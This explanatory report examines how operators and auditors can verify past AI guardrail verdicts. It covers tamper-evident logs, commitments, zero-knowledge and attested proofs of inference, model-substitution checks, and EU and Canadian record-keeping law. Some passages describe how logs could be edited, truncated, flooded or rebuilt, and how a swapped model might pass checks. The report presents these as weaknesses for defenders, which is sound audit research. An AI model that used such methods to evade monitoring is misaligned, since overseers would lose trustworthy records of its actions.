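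The Decision BOM gathers old results without evaluating the old policy again. The guide *Microsoft Agent Governance Toolkit* also describes a "replay debugging" feature, which reconstructs the sequence of events that led to a failure. Swiftward's *The AI Control Maturity Model* reported in June 2026 that the toolkit's maintainers listed a missing requirement, deterministic replay on the policy version that was live when the original decision was made. Swiftward sells a competing product, but its report is consistent with Microsoft's description of the Decision BOM.

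An operator could probably use the toolkit's parts to build a way to re-run past decisions. Microsoft commits in its *Architecture Decision Records* to keeping policy evaluation deterministic, and the policy engine loads its rules from an ordinary folder. If the operator had kept the March folder, the software version and the full request, an engineer could load them and re-evaluate the request. The toolkit's log has an optional field for the policy version, which would identify the right folder.

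### Linking entries with a hash chain

An auditor who relies on these fields also needs to know whether anyone has changed them. Many logs use a hash chain for this. Each entry has a link, which the software computes from the entry and the link before it:

L_i = H(L_(i−1), entry_i)

H is the hash function, and L_0 is a fixed starting value. Suppose the shop's log has three entries, and an employee later edits the second to make it look as though the guardrail allowed the padlock question. The links here are invented and shortened to four characters.

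| Entry | Original content | Stored link | Link recomputed after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | msg-48212, score 0.12, allow | a41c | a41c |
| 2 | msg-48213, score 0.71, block (edited to 0.61, allow) | 7be2 | 18f3 |
| 3 | msg-48214, score 0.35, allow | d590 | 62aa |

The auditor recomputes the links in order. The first matches, but the second comes out as 18f3 instead of 7be2, so someone has changed entry 2. If the employee had also replaced the stored 7be2 with 18f3, the mismatch would move to entry 3, whose link depends on the second link. To hide the edit, the employee would have to replace every later link as well.

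The hash protects only the fields that go into it. In the current draft of Microsoft's specification, these include the action, its outcome and a general data field, but not the policy version, the matched rule or the policy decision. Someone could change "transfers-7" to "transfers-8" in the entry for the blocked $800 payment, and the chain would still pass its check. The auditor would then apply the $1,000 limit and wrongly conclude that the guardrail had erred. Microsoft warns that the policy version is not yet protected and plans to add it to the hash in the next version of the specification, but its list of additions does not include the matched rule or the policy decision. In the meantime, an operator could protect all three by copying them into the general data field.

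A chain also can't reveal that its latest entries are missing. If the employee deletes entry 3, the log ends with entry 2 and the link 7be2, and the remaining entries are still consistent. *PerceptFence* (Negi and Beshane, 2026) reports this weakness in its own design, a privacy filter for AI assistants that watch a user's shared screen. Its checking function detects edits and reordering among the remaining entries, but it accepts a log with the end cut off, and even an empty one. The log exists only in the computer's memory, so if a crash wiped it, the empty log would pass the check.

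Someone who controls the whole system can replace the entire chain. New links are quick to compute, and the forged log will be as consistent as the original. ClinGuard signs each entry when it writes it, but an operator who holds the key can sign forged entries too, just as they could sign a forged manifest of archived files.

Solozobov describes a 1999 log format by Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey that limits the damage from a stolen key by continually changing its secret keys. An intruder who breaks in on Friday can't alter Thursday's entries without detection, but can still delete entries or add false ones from then on.

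### Merkle trees and outside anchors

A Merkle tree arranges the hashes of log entries in pairs. With four entries, whose hashes are h1 to h4, the software computes

h12 = H(h1, h2)

h34 = H(h3, h4)

root = H(h12, h34)

To show that entry 2 belongs to the log, the operator gives the auditor the entry, h1, h34 and the root. The auditor hashes the entry to get h2, combines it with h1 to get h12, and combines that with h34. If the result equals the root, the entry was in the tree. The auditor doesn't need to see the other three entries. For a log of about a million entries, the proof needs only 20 hashes besides the root, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each.

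The tree's speed is a minor benefit for most guardrails. Wu and colleagues checked an ordinary chain of 100,000 entries in 656 milliseconds, so ten million would take about a minute at the same rate. The tree is more useful when the operator wants to prove one entry to someone who should not read the rest of the log, such as the customer who asked about the padlock.

The operator can still rebuild a chain or a tree, so somebody else has to hold a copy of the latest link or root. This is called anchoring. If the shop had sent d590 to an outside witness at noon, an auditor could see in September that the log no longer contained that link. The witness would not need to store any customer's message.

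Anchoring protects only what the operator has already anchored. If the shop sends a link every day at noon, an employee could delete an entry made at 12:05 p.m. any time before the next noon without detection. Sending a link every minute would shorten the gap to a minute. The amount of integrity data need not grow with traffic. Solozobov cites a design that arranges its tree by time instead of by entry and needs about 8 KB per hour for each device, however many events the device logs.

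Wu and colleagues require that the latest hash be published regularly to an outside witness, that the log be kept in storage that can't be rewritten, and that the hospital's oversight staff have a read-only copy. They don't consider a blockchain worthwhile inside one hospital, because it would add cost without strengthening these controls. They think it could be useful between organisations with no common administrator, such as a hospital and an insurer. Microsoft's specification permits anchoring, but in the current preview the anchoring function only marks the record as "local".

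### Decisions missing from the log

A perfectly preserved log may still omit decisions, and hashes cannot reveal entries that the software never wrote. These omissions are often deliberate, because many operators are more interested in what their guardrail blocked than in what it allowed.

Suppose the shop's guardrail blocks 100 of 10,000 messages in a week and logs only those. An auditor can look for customers it blocked by mistake, but can't find a message that it wrongly allowed, such as a question about how to break into a neighbour's shed that passed with a score of 0.40. The shop also can't test an update properly. ClinGuard's design requires operators to test each policy change on stored cases and look for both newly allowed and newly blocked actions. With a log of blocks alone, the shop could find blocked messages that the new version would allow, but not allowed messages that it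 would start to block.

Negi and Beshane's filter has a similar gap. It logs each time it keeps sensitive content out of the assistant's memory, but has no entry type for writes it permits. In a test with eleven invented cases, the full system logged 23 events, but none of the ten writes to memory. If one of those writes had contained a password, the log would not have helped an investigator find it.

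OpenShell, NVIDIA's runtime for agents, logs every attempt to open an outside connection. Each entry records the destination, the program responsible and whether the connection was allowed or denied. This is enough to check a rule about which sites an agent may contact, but not a rule about what it may send them.

Entries can also go missing when the system is busy. Microsoft's specification requires the toolkit to audit every relevant action but forbids the logging software from delaying a decision. Governance events wait in a queue for export, with room for 1,024 by default, and when the queue is full the software discards the oldest. If exports fail five times in a row, it stops trying for 60 seconds. At 18 events per second, 1,080 would arrive in that time, more than the queue can hold. An attacker could flood the queue to push out an earlier event. The software has to count the events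 it discards, so the operator can learn how many are missing but not which verdicts they contained.

The alternative is to write each entry before releasing the verdict, and to block the request if writing fails. This closes the gap but makes the service depend on its log. The added delay is probably small for a guardrail around a language model. When Wu and colleagues ran 32 clients at once, adding an entry to the ledger took a median of 9.1 milliseconds, while the call to the language model took 26.8 seconds. A log outage is the greater concern, and whether to block requests during one depends on the action. A shop might let its chatbot answer questions for a minute without a log, but a bank would probably not want an agent to make payments without one.

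An operator can look for missing entries by comparing the log with a count from another system. If the shop's web server received 10,412 messages in a day and the enforcement log has 10,398 entries, 14 messages have no recorded verdict. Numbering each message before the guardrail checks it would show which ones. This works best if different people control the two systems, because someone who controls both can remove the same message from each.

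### What sampling costs an audit

Operators may store full details for only some cases. A random sample is good for estimating rates. Suppose a guardrail allows a million messages a month, 1,000 of them wrongly, and the operator keeps a random 1%. The sample will contain about 10,000 messages, of which about 10 were wrongly allowed. If reviewers find exactly 10, they can estimate the error rate at 0.1%, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.05% to 0.18%.

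The same sample is of little use for a particular dispute, since there is a 99% chance that it doesn't include the case. It can also easily miss rare failures. If 50 of the million messages contained instructions for a serious crime, a 1% sample would have about a 61% chance (0.99^50) of including none of them.

The "sampled" tier in Solozobov's format stores extra detail when a decision's risk is above a set level, the model's confidence is too low, or some other alert applies, rather than at random. This is a sensible way to keep borderline cases, but it is likely to miss confident mistakes. If a classifier gave a dangerous message a score of 0.05, the system might treat the message as routine and keep only a lightweight record, without the text. An auditor who found few errors among the detailed records could not assume that the rest were equally good. Each record includes its tier, so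 the auditor can tell that the operator shortened a lightweight record on purpose.

Solozobov's main argument for tiers is speed. He estimates, but has not measured, that full records would reduce the capacity of tamper-evident logs by a factor of 10 to 50 compared with published tests, which mostly used very small records. This reduction matters more for systems that make many thousands of decisions per second than for a shop's chatbot. At moderate traffic, storage cost is a weak reason to sample. A million full 20 KB records a day would take up 7.3 TB in a year, which would cost about $146 a month to store at $0.02 per gigabyte. Privacy is a better reason to keep less, since a full log contains everything customers wrote.

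If an operator has to sample, it could keep full entries for every block, every override and every score near the threshold, plus a random share of the remaining allowed cases. Each entry should include the probability that the system would keep it. An auditor can then count an entry from a 1% sample as about 100 similar cases and a block, which the system always keeps, as one, to avoid overstating how often the guardrail blocks. For cases without a full entry, a short entry with the score and the hashes of the message, ruleset and weights would still be useful. If a customer later produced a copy of the message that matched the hash, and the verdict had not depended on other context, the operator could re-run the check.

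## Proving a past verdict to someone who does not trust the operator

Suppose the customer with the padlock suspects that an employee of the hardware shop blocked the message on a whim. Because the shop holds the weights, the ruleset and the log, it could train a new classifier that scores the message 0.71, write the new hash into the March entry, and recompute every later link in the log. An auditor who re-ran the decision would find that everything matched. Hashes and archives can reveal mistakes and tampering by intruders, but they protect against a dishonest operator only if an outsider received the hashes before the dispute.

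If the shop instead published its classifier, ruleset and log from the start, anyone could reword a dangerous question until the classifier let it through, and strangers could read the customers' messages. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2016) describes the same conflict in government. The US tax authority looks for signs of evasion in tax returns, and tax cheats would avoid those signs if they knew them. Publishing a rule also wouldn't prove that it decided a particular case.

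### Committing to the rules in advance

Kroll and colleagues argue that operators should at least be able to demonstrate procedural regularity. This means that everyone went through the same procedure, and that nobody designed it to disadvantage a particular person. It has four parts:

- The operator used the same policy for every decision.
- The operator settled and recorded the policy before knowing whom it would affect.
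- The policy and the inputs are enough to reproduce each decision.
- Nobody with an interest in the result controls any random inputs.

An operator can prove when it settled a policy, without revealing the policy, by publishing a commitment. A common way to make one is

C = H(P, r)

Here P is the ruleset, r is a long random number and H is a hash function. Before making any decisions, the operator publishes C somewhere with a reliable date, such as a newspaper, and keeps P and r secret. If a court later asks for the rules, the operator hands over P and r, and the court hashes them. If the result equals C, the operator had that exact ruleset on the date of publication. Kroll and colleagues compare this to a sealed document held by a third party, with r as the "opening key".

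The random number r prevents guessing. Suppose the shop's rules were public except for the threshold. Without r, a stranger could hash the ruleset with every threshold from 0.01 to 0.99 and find the right one in at most 99 attempts. A random 256-bit number makes this search infeasible.

If the shop committed only to the ruleset, it could still swap its classifier. It should therefore commit to the whole manifest, including the hashes of the weights and software, and publish a new commitment before each retrained version goes live. This is impractical for a system that learns from every case because, as Kroll and colleagues point out, anything disclosed about such a system is immediately out of date.

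A dishonest operator could also publish two commitments, one to a strict ruleset and one to a lenient one, and later open whichever suited it. To rule this out, the shop could name a single commitment in the reply it sends with each verdict. The shop could still refuse to open the commitment or claim to have lost r. Kroll and colleagues suggest that overseers should then assume the worst about the missing file, as US courts may when a party deliberately destroys electronic evidence.

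### Proving a verdict without revealing the rules

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. In the scheme Kroll and colleagues describe, the operator publishes separate commitments to the policy, the inputs in one case, and the decision. It then publishes a proof that the committed policy, applied to the committed inputs, gives the committed decision. Anyone can check the proof, and a court can still order the operator to open the commitments.

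These proofs use random tests that a false calculation would almost certainly fail. For example, to test a claim that the matrices X and Y multiply to give Z, a checker can pick a random column of numbers u and compare X(Yu) with Zu. This takes much less work than multiplying X by Y, and if Z is wrong, the two results will almost certainly differ. Proof systems for AI models apply similar tests to every step of the calculation. If the proof has to be zero-knowledge, they also mask the numbers that the checker sees.

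Kroll and colleagues apply these tools to the US Diversity Visa Lottery, which grants 50,000 permanent resident visas a year to people from underrepresented countries. The State Department groups applicants by country of birth, puts each group in random order, and takes a calculated number from the top of each list. Some applicants suspect favouritism, and winners may face reprisals from people who think they collaborated with the US government. The 2012 lottery also gave wrong results at first because of programming errors.

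Publishing the software would not resolve these suspicions, because the software took its random numbers from the computer's operating system and would produce different winners on each run. Publishing the applications would violate the applicants' privacy. The department could replace names with record numbers, but officials could then assign the winning numbers to people they favoured.

Kroll and colleagues propose that the department publish commitments to its source code and to the applications. The program would calculate the random order from a seed, so running it again would give the same list. The department would create the seed by combining a number it had committed to earlier with numbers from a public draw, which would stop it from choosing a convenient seed. It would then publish a zero-knowledge proof that the committed program and applications produced the announced result.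 Applicants could check the lottery without seeing each other's details.

The proof would not show whether officials had added fake applications, although Kroll and colleagues point to research on secure electronic voting for methods that could. An oversight body would also have to read the code and decide whether it followed the law, and people would still have to judge whether the law itself is fair. Similarly, a proof could establish that the committed classifier blocked the padlock question, but someone would still have to decide whether a hardware shop should block it.

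### Four ways to check the calculation

A zero-knowledge proof is one of four main ways to check a verdict after the operator has committed to a version.

| Method | What a doubter has to trust | What it reveals | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-execution by an auditor | The auditor | The weights, rules and message, to the auditor | The auditor's time and one run |
| Deposit with a third party | The depositary, and whoever runs the check | Nothing until a dispute if the files are encrypted, then the same as above | Storage of every version and one run |
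| Attestation by secure hardware | The chip maker's keys, firmware and physical protections | Hashes of the software and weights | Suitable chips from the start |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The cryptography and the program that checks the proof | The commitments, the proof and sometimes the model's architecture | Seconds to minutes of computing per verdict |

**Re-execution** usually requires the fewest resources if both sides trust the auditor, who checks the archived files against the commitment and re-runs the case. This tests the calculation but does not show whether the operator falsified the inputs. Salfeld-Nebgen (2026), in *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, proposes a solution for high-risk actions by AI agents. Before an agent can release new software, for example, it has to collect signed statements from separate services that test the code, manage its review and scan it for security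 flaws. A fixed rule then requires, among other things, that the tests cover at least 80% of the code and that two people have approved it.

A third party can later verify the signatures and reapply the rule. The operator can't invent a test result without the testing service's secret key, although Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges that a compromised service could sign a false one. No outside service can confirm a chat message this way, so the shop's customer should keep a copy.

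**Deposit** means giving each version to an independent organisation before it goes live. Unlike a commitment, a deposit still works if the operator loses the files or refuses to hand them over. Canada's federal rules on automated decisions use a related idea for proprietary software, but the government department using the software keeps the delivered versions. The depositary needs the tokenizer, software and settings as well as the weights, and should test that it can run them. A deposit can't prove that the operator used the deposited version. The shop could deposit one classifier and run another, so the auditor has to compare re-run scores with those the shop logged and anchored at the time.

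**Hardware attestation** can provide evidence of a past verdict that doesn't rely on the operator's word. As a secure machine starts, a chip hashes each piece of software the machine loads and signs the hashes with a secret key that the manufacturer vouches for. To support a later audit, that software would also have to hash the model weights, and the machine would have to sign a record linking that hash to the message and verdict. An auditor could then verify the record without running the classifier.

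Companies already use attestation for other purposes. According to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, Google's Private AI Compute gives a machine its credentials only if the machine's attestation matches Google's internal reference values. noze also describes a 2025 design from Anthropic and Pattern Labs in which a server releases keys only to machines with the right measurements. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* presents this work as a way to protect model weights and users' data. An outsider checking a verdict would also need a public list that matches each measurement to a guardrail version.

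Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, objects that attestation shifts trust to the chip maker's keys and firmware, and to the chip's resistance to attacks that extract secrets from its physical behaviour. Attestation also ties the operator to certain processors. The objections are reasonable, but a chip maker has little reason to help an operator lie about a guardrail decision, so attestation may be enough for most disputes. *AViD Workshop 2026*, an account from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes proving which version of a model is running as feasible with current methods.

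### How long a proof takes

Published proving times are mostly for general language models, but proving time depends mainly on the model's size and design and the length of the text. Guard models come in many sizes. The one trained in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) has 395 million weights. According to *ExpGuard* (2026), Meta built the first Llama Guard on a model with 7 billion weights and the third on one with 8 billion, while Google's ShieldGemma models range from 2 to 27 billion.

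Na's classifier is close in size to GPT-2 Medium, which has about 355 million weights. In *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), a proof for GPT-2 Medium took 222 seconds for 16 tokens on 32 processor threads. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports proof times of 41 to 59 seconds for 512 tokens with models of 1 to 2 billion weights, slightly smaller than the smallest ShieldGemma. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), an earlier system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds to make a proof for Llama-2-7B, the model underlying the first Llama Guard, and 2.4 seconds to check it.

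The newest systems are much faster. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proved the output of a 32-billion-weight model on 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, at a cost of 6.4 cents. If the time were proportional to the number of weights, an 8-billion-weight guard model would take about 23 seconds. *ZKTorch* (2025), using CPUs instead of a GPU, reported 599 seconds for GPT-2, which has less than 1% as many weights as the model in *Sable*.

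Delaying every chat message by 23 seconds would be impractical, but the shop would need a proof only for disputed verdicts and could make it months later. But *Sable*'s proofs are not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would reveal a secret model's weights, so the system is better suited to openly available models.

FlashProve, an open-source prototype from Anthropic and several partners, hides the weights. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that the prototype processes about 110 tokens per second on one H100 GPU, so a 1,024-token request takes about nine seconds of GPU time. Checking the 19 MB proof takes 17 to 21 seconds on an ordinary processor. The operator must first commit to the weights, which takes 39 minutes, and one commitment covers about 16 million requests.

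By default, a FlashProve proof covers only the model's most likely next token, which would suit a guard model whose verdict is a single word, "safe" or "unsafe". But Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) notes that FlashProve accepts at most 1,024 tokens and works only with mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. Llama Guard 3 uses all of its weights for every token, so FlashProve would need changes to support it.

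Both systems also prove the output of a whole-number version of the model, because ordinary floating-point results depend on the serving conditions. On Wikipedia articles, Solberg's whole-number model chose the same next token as the original in 86.3% of positions. A guard model choosing between two words would probably agree more often, but even one disagreement could leave an honest operator unable to prove the verdict it gave. The shop, for example, can't use such a proof for its ordinary classifier's March verdict if the two versions disagree. An operator can avoid this problem by using the whole-number version from the start.

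Song's system avoids the conversion by testing random parts of the original floating-point calculation, with an allowance for rounding. A proof for a model with 600 million weights took about 450 seconds on a GPU. Song designed the system to catch providers who save money by running a cheaper model. At the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation undetected. Song also explicitly excludes small changes made to the output after the full computation, and falsifying one guardrail verdict would be such a change.

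### Accepting small differences

An auditor who can run the model may not need a proof, but does need to distinguish harmless rounding differences from a swapped model. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) makes this distinction using a compact record of the model's internal numbers.

While the model runs, the operator takes the 128 largest values in its final hidden layer, the last set of internal numbers before the output. Large values are useful because rounding rarely changes them much. The software encodes the values and their positions in 258 bytes and makes one such record for the input and another for every 32 tokens of output. An auditor later runs the same text through the claimed model and compares the values. A computer stores each value as an exponent, which sets its rough size, and a mantissa, which holds its digits. With 16-bit bf16 numbers, the check passes if:

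- no more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ
- the mantissas with matching exponents differ by no more than 10 units on average
- the median difference between those mantissas is no more than 8 units.

Ong and colleagues chose these limits after comparing honest runs on different GPUs and with different software. Among those runs, the highest number of mismatched exponents was 28, the largest average difference was 6.3 and the largest median difference was 4, each under a different setup. Secretly adding instructions to the prompt caused at least 67 mismatches, and using another model caused at least 125. The method raised no false alarms and missed no changes in these tests, but the lack of false alarms is not independent evidence of its accuracy because the same honest runs were used to set the limits.

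Ong and colleagues also warn that a slightly fine-tuned model is much harder to detect than a different model. A retrained guardrail classifier may differ only slightly from its predecessor, so an operator might pass the check with the wrong version. An auditor would therefore have to test the check's limits on successive releases of the same classifier.

Checking is fast enough for routine use. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), a project that trained a language model on computers belonging to many people, used TOPLOC to check the computers' output up to 100 times faster than they generated it. Most of this speed comes from reading a finished text all at once instead of writing it token by token. A guardrail that returns only a score or one word would gain little speed this way, but re-running its verdicts doesn't take much compute.

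Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, offer a method that needs no internal record. For each token of output, the auditor runs the claimed model with the same random seed and calculates

δ = z(auditor's token) − z(operator's token)

where z is the score that the auditor's copy gives a token after adding the seeded randomness. If both chose the same token, δ is zero. Rounding can cause a small gap when two tokens are nearly tied, while a large gap suggests a different model or setting. The auditor averages δ over many tokens and compares the average with honest runs on trusted machines.

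Karvonen and colleagues evaluated the method with a false alarm rate of 1% on honest batches. It detected a model compressed to 4-bit weights almost perfectly within 300 tokens. It typically needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect a subtler change, lower precision in the model's stored context. An auditor could pool thousands of one-word verdicts to test whether the operator generally ran the claimed guardrail, but a single false verdict would barely change the average.

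A second version of the method is more promising for individual verdicts. The operator multiplies the internal values by a random matrix, which condenses thousands of numbers into a few, and stores the result. The auditor repeats this and measures the distance between the two results. Two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit weights almost perfectly, but the subtler change took up to 20 tokens with the noisiest model.

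The tolerance depends partly on which runs the auditor counts as honest. For one model, running the same weights in different software produced differences about as large as those from reduced precision. Karvonen and colleagues left that software out of their main set of honest runs and noted that users have to decide which differences they accept. An operator and auditor should agree on which differences to accept before a dispute, because a wide tolerance would make a substitute harder to detect.

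Both papers' methods require the auditor to have the weights and the operator to have committed to its records in time. If the shop could record the internal values as late as September, it could calculate them from a substitute classifier. It should therefore include the values in the log entry and send the latest link of the hash chain to an outsider soon after the verdict.

### Verdicts close to the threshold

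Even with a well-chosen tolerance, an auditor can't verify every verdict. Suppose the auditor accepts scores that differ from the re-run by up to d. If the re-run's score is within d of the threshold, both "allow" and "block" are consistent with honest operation.

For example, the shop's threshold is 0.70, and an auditor accepts differences of up to 0.001. The log records a score of 0.6998 and the verdict "allow" for a message, but the re-run produces 0.7003 and "block". The difference could come from rounding or from an employee who changed the score to help a friend, and the auditor can't tell which from this case alone. If the re-run had produced 0.93, the mismatch would have been strong evidence of a fault or a false record.

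Reducing d to 0.0001 would make fewer verdicts ambiguous, but the auditor would then reject some honest scores. Sending scores between 0.69 and 0.71 to a staff member would create two new thresholds, each with ambiguous cases. This may still be worthwhile, because rounding could then change "allow" to "escalate" but not to "block".

The ambiguity disappears only if the tolerance is zero. That is possible if the operator recomputes close scores on a fixed setup before giving the verdict, or if the guardrail uses only integer arithmetic.

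If exact repetition is impossible, an auditor can still look for a pattern across many ambiguous cases. Suppose 20 verdicts changed when they were re-run, and the logged verdict was the more lenient one every time. If rounding were equally likely to push a score either way, the chance of all 20 changing in the same direction would be about 1 in 500,000. Manipulation would be a serious possibility once the auditor had ruled out a hardware or software difference that shifted every score the same way.

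## Legal duties to keep versions and logs, and duties to delete

An auditor can't check an old verdict if the operator has deleted the files. Some laws require operators to keep records of automated decisions, while data protection law limits how long they may keep people's messages.

| Duty | Example | Minimum period | Would it make a re-run possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log events | EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Six months | Only if the log includes the full input and exact versions, which the Act doesn't demand |
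| Keep documentation | EU AI Act, Articles 11 and 18 | Ten years | No, because a description of a model can't be run |
| Keep old versions | Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | None in the clause | Partly, because it preserves software but not inputs |
| Explain decisions | GDPR, EU AI Act and Digital Services Act | Six months for complaints to online platforms | No, because a stored reason can be enough |

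### When the EU AI Act covers a guardrail

The AI Act's logging and documentation duties apply to high-risk AI systems. A system is generally high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III, which includes hiring, credit scoring and law enforcement. A system can also be high-risk if it is a safety component of a product, such as a medical device, that is covered by the laws in Annex I and needs an independent assessment.

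No operator has these duties yet because the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. According to the European Union's *Article 12*, the logging duty now starts on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and on 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems.

The hardware shop's guardrail would still be exempt after those dates because a shop's support chatbot is in neither category. But a similar classifier would be part of a high-risk system if it screened job applicants' answers before an AI system ranked them.

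The amendment defines a safety component partly by its purpose, which can be to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property. Many guardrails seem to fit this definition, such as one that stops a chatbot from recommending dangerous doses of medicine. But a guardrail is high-risk only if it also belongs to a product that Annex I covers, or to critical infrastructure such as a water supply, which Annex III covers. A guardrail that checked an AI agent's commands to water pumps would probably qualify.

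An operator outside these categories may still need evidence of what its guardrail did. The amendment bans AI systems that generate intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. If a system has another purpose, the ban depends partly on whether it has "reasonable and adequate" safety measures to prevent such images. The ban doesn't require anyone to archive a guardrail, but if a regulator asks in July about images generated in January, a company that kept only its current filter would struggle to show what the January one could block.

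### Six months of logs and ten years of documents

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and major changes to the system, and monitor it in use. The appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping* notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on what data to record. A log with only times, verdicts and errors might satisfy a regulator in some cases, but it would only let someone look up a past decision, not reproduce it.

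Article 12 lists minimum log contents for one use, remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. The log must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. The list does not include the model version. It also covers only inputs that produced a match, so nobody could later re-run the system on a face it had missed.

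*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logging inputs, outputs and model versions is not enough when people and AI systems work together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles or poor oversight. On this view, the log for an escalated message should also show how a staff member reviewed it. This would help an investigator judge the human decision, but re-running the guardrail would still require the model version and the full input.

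Article 19 requires providers (the companies that develop the system or sell it under their name) to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system. Both articles require a period that suits the system's purpose, so six months may be too short for some systems. Both also allow other laws, particularly data protection law, to set a different period. The 2026 amendment changed neither article.

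Six months is short for this kind of dispute. If these rules covered the padlock question and keeping the log for six months satisfied them, the shop could delete the 3 March entry on 3 September, and an auditor who arrived a week later would have no entry to re-run.

Article 18 requires providers to keep documentation much longer, for ten years after the system goes on the market. Article 11 and Annex IV require it to describe the system's version, the software and hardware it needs, its training data, its test results and later changes. Annex IV doesn't require a copy of the weights, so nine years later an authority could read how accurate a classifier was in testing but might be unable to run it.

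The amendment also gives the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, authority over certain systems, including those whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model and those built into very large online platforms. The AI Office can demand information and carry out inspections, but these powers help an investigation only if the provider still has the old files.

The Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. A provider that buys its guardrail from another company may be able to use this agreement to require delivery of every retrained version. Free, open-source tools are exempt from the written-agreement requirement unless they are general-purpose AI models, but the provider can usually download and archive the exempt tools itself.

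### Duties to explain a decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to meaningful information about how certain automated decisions work. *Explain Yourself* (Evans, Nance and colleagues, 2025) notes that both the EU and British versions uphold a right to an explanation of decisions that significantly affect people. A rejected loan could have such an effect, but most blocked chatbot messages probably don't.

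Hamburg's data protection commissioner fined a financial company €492,000 for not properly explaining automated credit card rejections to customers who asked. Clyde & Co's *Lessons from Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information’s €492,000* (2025) connects the case to two rulings by the EU's highest court on automated decisions.

Clyde & Co also describe Article 86 of the AI Act, which adds a right to an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk system significantly affects someone's rights, health or safety. They give a starting date of 2 August 2026 but wrote before the amendment. Since the main duties for high-risk systems now start later, the right may have little practical effect until December 2027.

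Explaining a past decision doesn't require re-running the classifier. Suppose a bank rejects a loan application in March and retrains its classifier in June. If it saved the main reasons in March, it can give them to the applicant in September. Running the June classifier wouldn't explain the March decision, because it might produce different reasons. If the bank also kept the March weights, it could raise the income figure in the application in small steps to find the level at which the old classifier would have approved the loan.

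### Moderation decisions under the Digital Services Act

Article 17 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online intermediaries, requires services that store users' content to give a statement of reasons when they remove or demote a post because it is illegal or breaks their terms. The statement must include the facts behind the decision, the rule the post broke and the ways to challenge the decision. It must also disclose any use of automated means to find the post or make the decision. It doesn't have to include the model version, the score or the threshold.

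Under Article 20, online platforms must accept complaints for at least six months after a decision. Qualified staff must supervise how complaints are handled, and platforms can't decide complaints by automated means alone. Small companies generally don't have to run a complaint system.

Suppose a social network removed the comment "Arthropods are invertebrate animals that" because Perspective gave it a score of 0.84. In its statement of reasons, the network would tell the user that an automated tool had flagged the comment as abusive. If the user complained five months later, a staff member could read the comment and restore it without the old score or model. The user would probably prefer this to a re-run, which would only confirm that the mistake came from Perspective.

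A regulator investigating why the network removed thousands of harmless comments would have more use for the old model. Article 15 requires moderation reports to include indicators of the accuracy and error rate of automated tools, but these figures can't show how a tool treated a particular comment.

The Digital Services Act probably doesn't apply to the padlock question, because the shop's customer was asking a chatbot for an answer, not posting a message for the shop to store or publish.

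### Canada's duty to keep released versions

Canada has a more direct duty to keep old software. The 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers proprietary software in clause 6.2.5.1. Suppliers must give the government department all released versions of the components used in an automated decision system, and the department must safeguard them. The government also keeps the right to test old versions for an audit, investigation or court case, and to let outside experts review them. So the department doesn't have to rely on the supplier to find an old version during a dispute.

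The clause has probably changed since then. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a consultation draft, moved the duty to clause 6.2.5 and extended it from proprietary components to all software components. The directive was amended on 24 June 2025, according to the government's *Progress on AI in government*. Mabkhout's *Directive* (2026) cites the testing and review rights in the 2025 version as clauses 6.2.6.1 and 6.2.6.2, the same numbers as in the draft. This suggests that the broader duty is now in clause 6.2.5, although some other clauses are numbered differently from the draft.

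The directive governs administrative decisions, not AI companies' guardrails. An administrative decision affects people's legal rights, privileges or interests; deciding whether someone qualifies for a benefit is one example. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive covers about 97 institutions but excludes email spam filters and chatbots that only direct people to government websites.

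The duty has two weaknesses as a template for guardrails. The term "software components" doesn't clearly include a classifier's weights, its thresholds or the settings of its serving stack. A contract that named these items would be clearer. The duty is also hard to apply to hosted models, because a supplier that only returns scores over the internet never delivers the model.

According to the scope guide, retraining a system from before April 2020 doesn't bring it under the directive if it has no significant effect on the system's analytical capabilities or functioning. This reasonably avoids repeating an impact assessment after every update, but it would be a poor rule for deciding which versions to archive. Even minor retraining can change verdicts, so a duty meant to support re-runs has to cover every version that goes live.

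It is also uncertain how well departments comply. Mabkhout reports that the government had published only 32 of the directive's mandatory impact assessments by 2026, although its AI register listed more than 400 systems. Many of those systems may fall outside the directive, and the figures don't cover archived software. Still, the low count is a reason to check that a department has the old versions before relying on having them. Mabkhout also notes that the directive gives people affected by a decision no specific remedy if a department breaks the rules.

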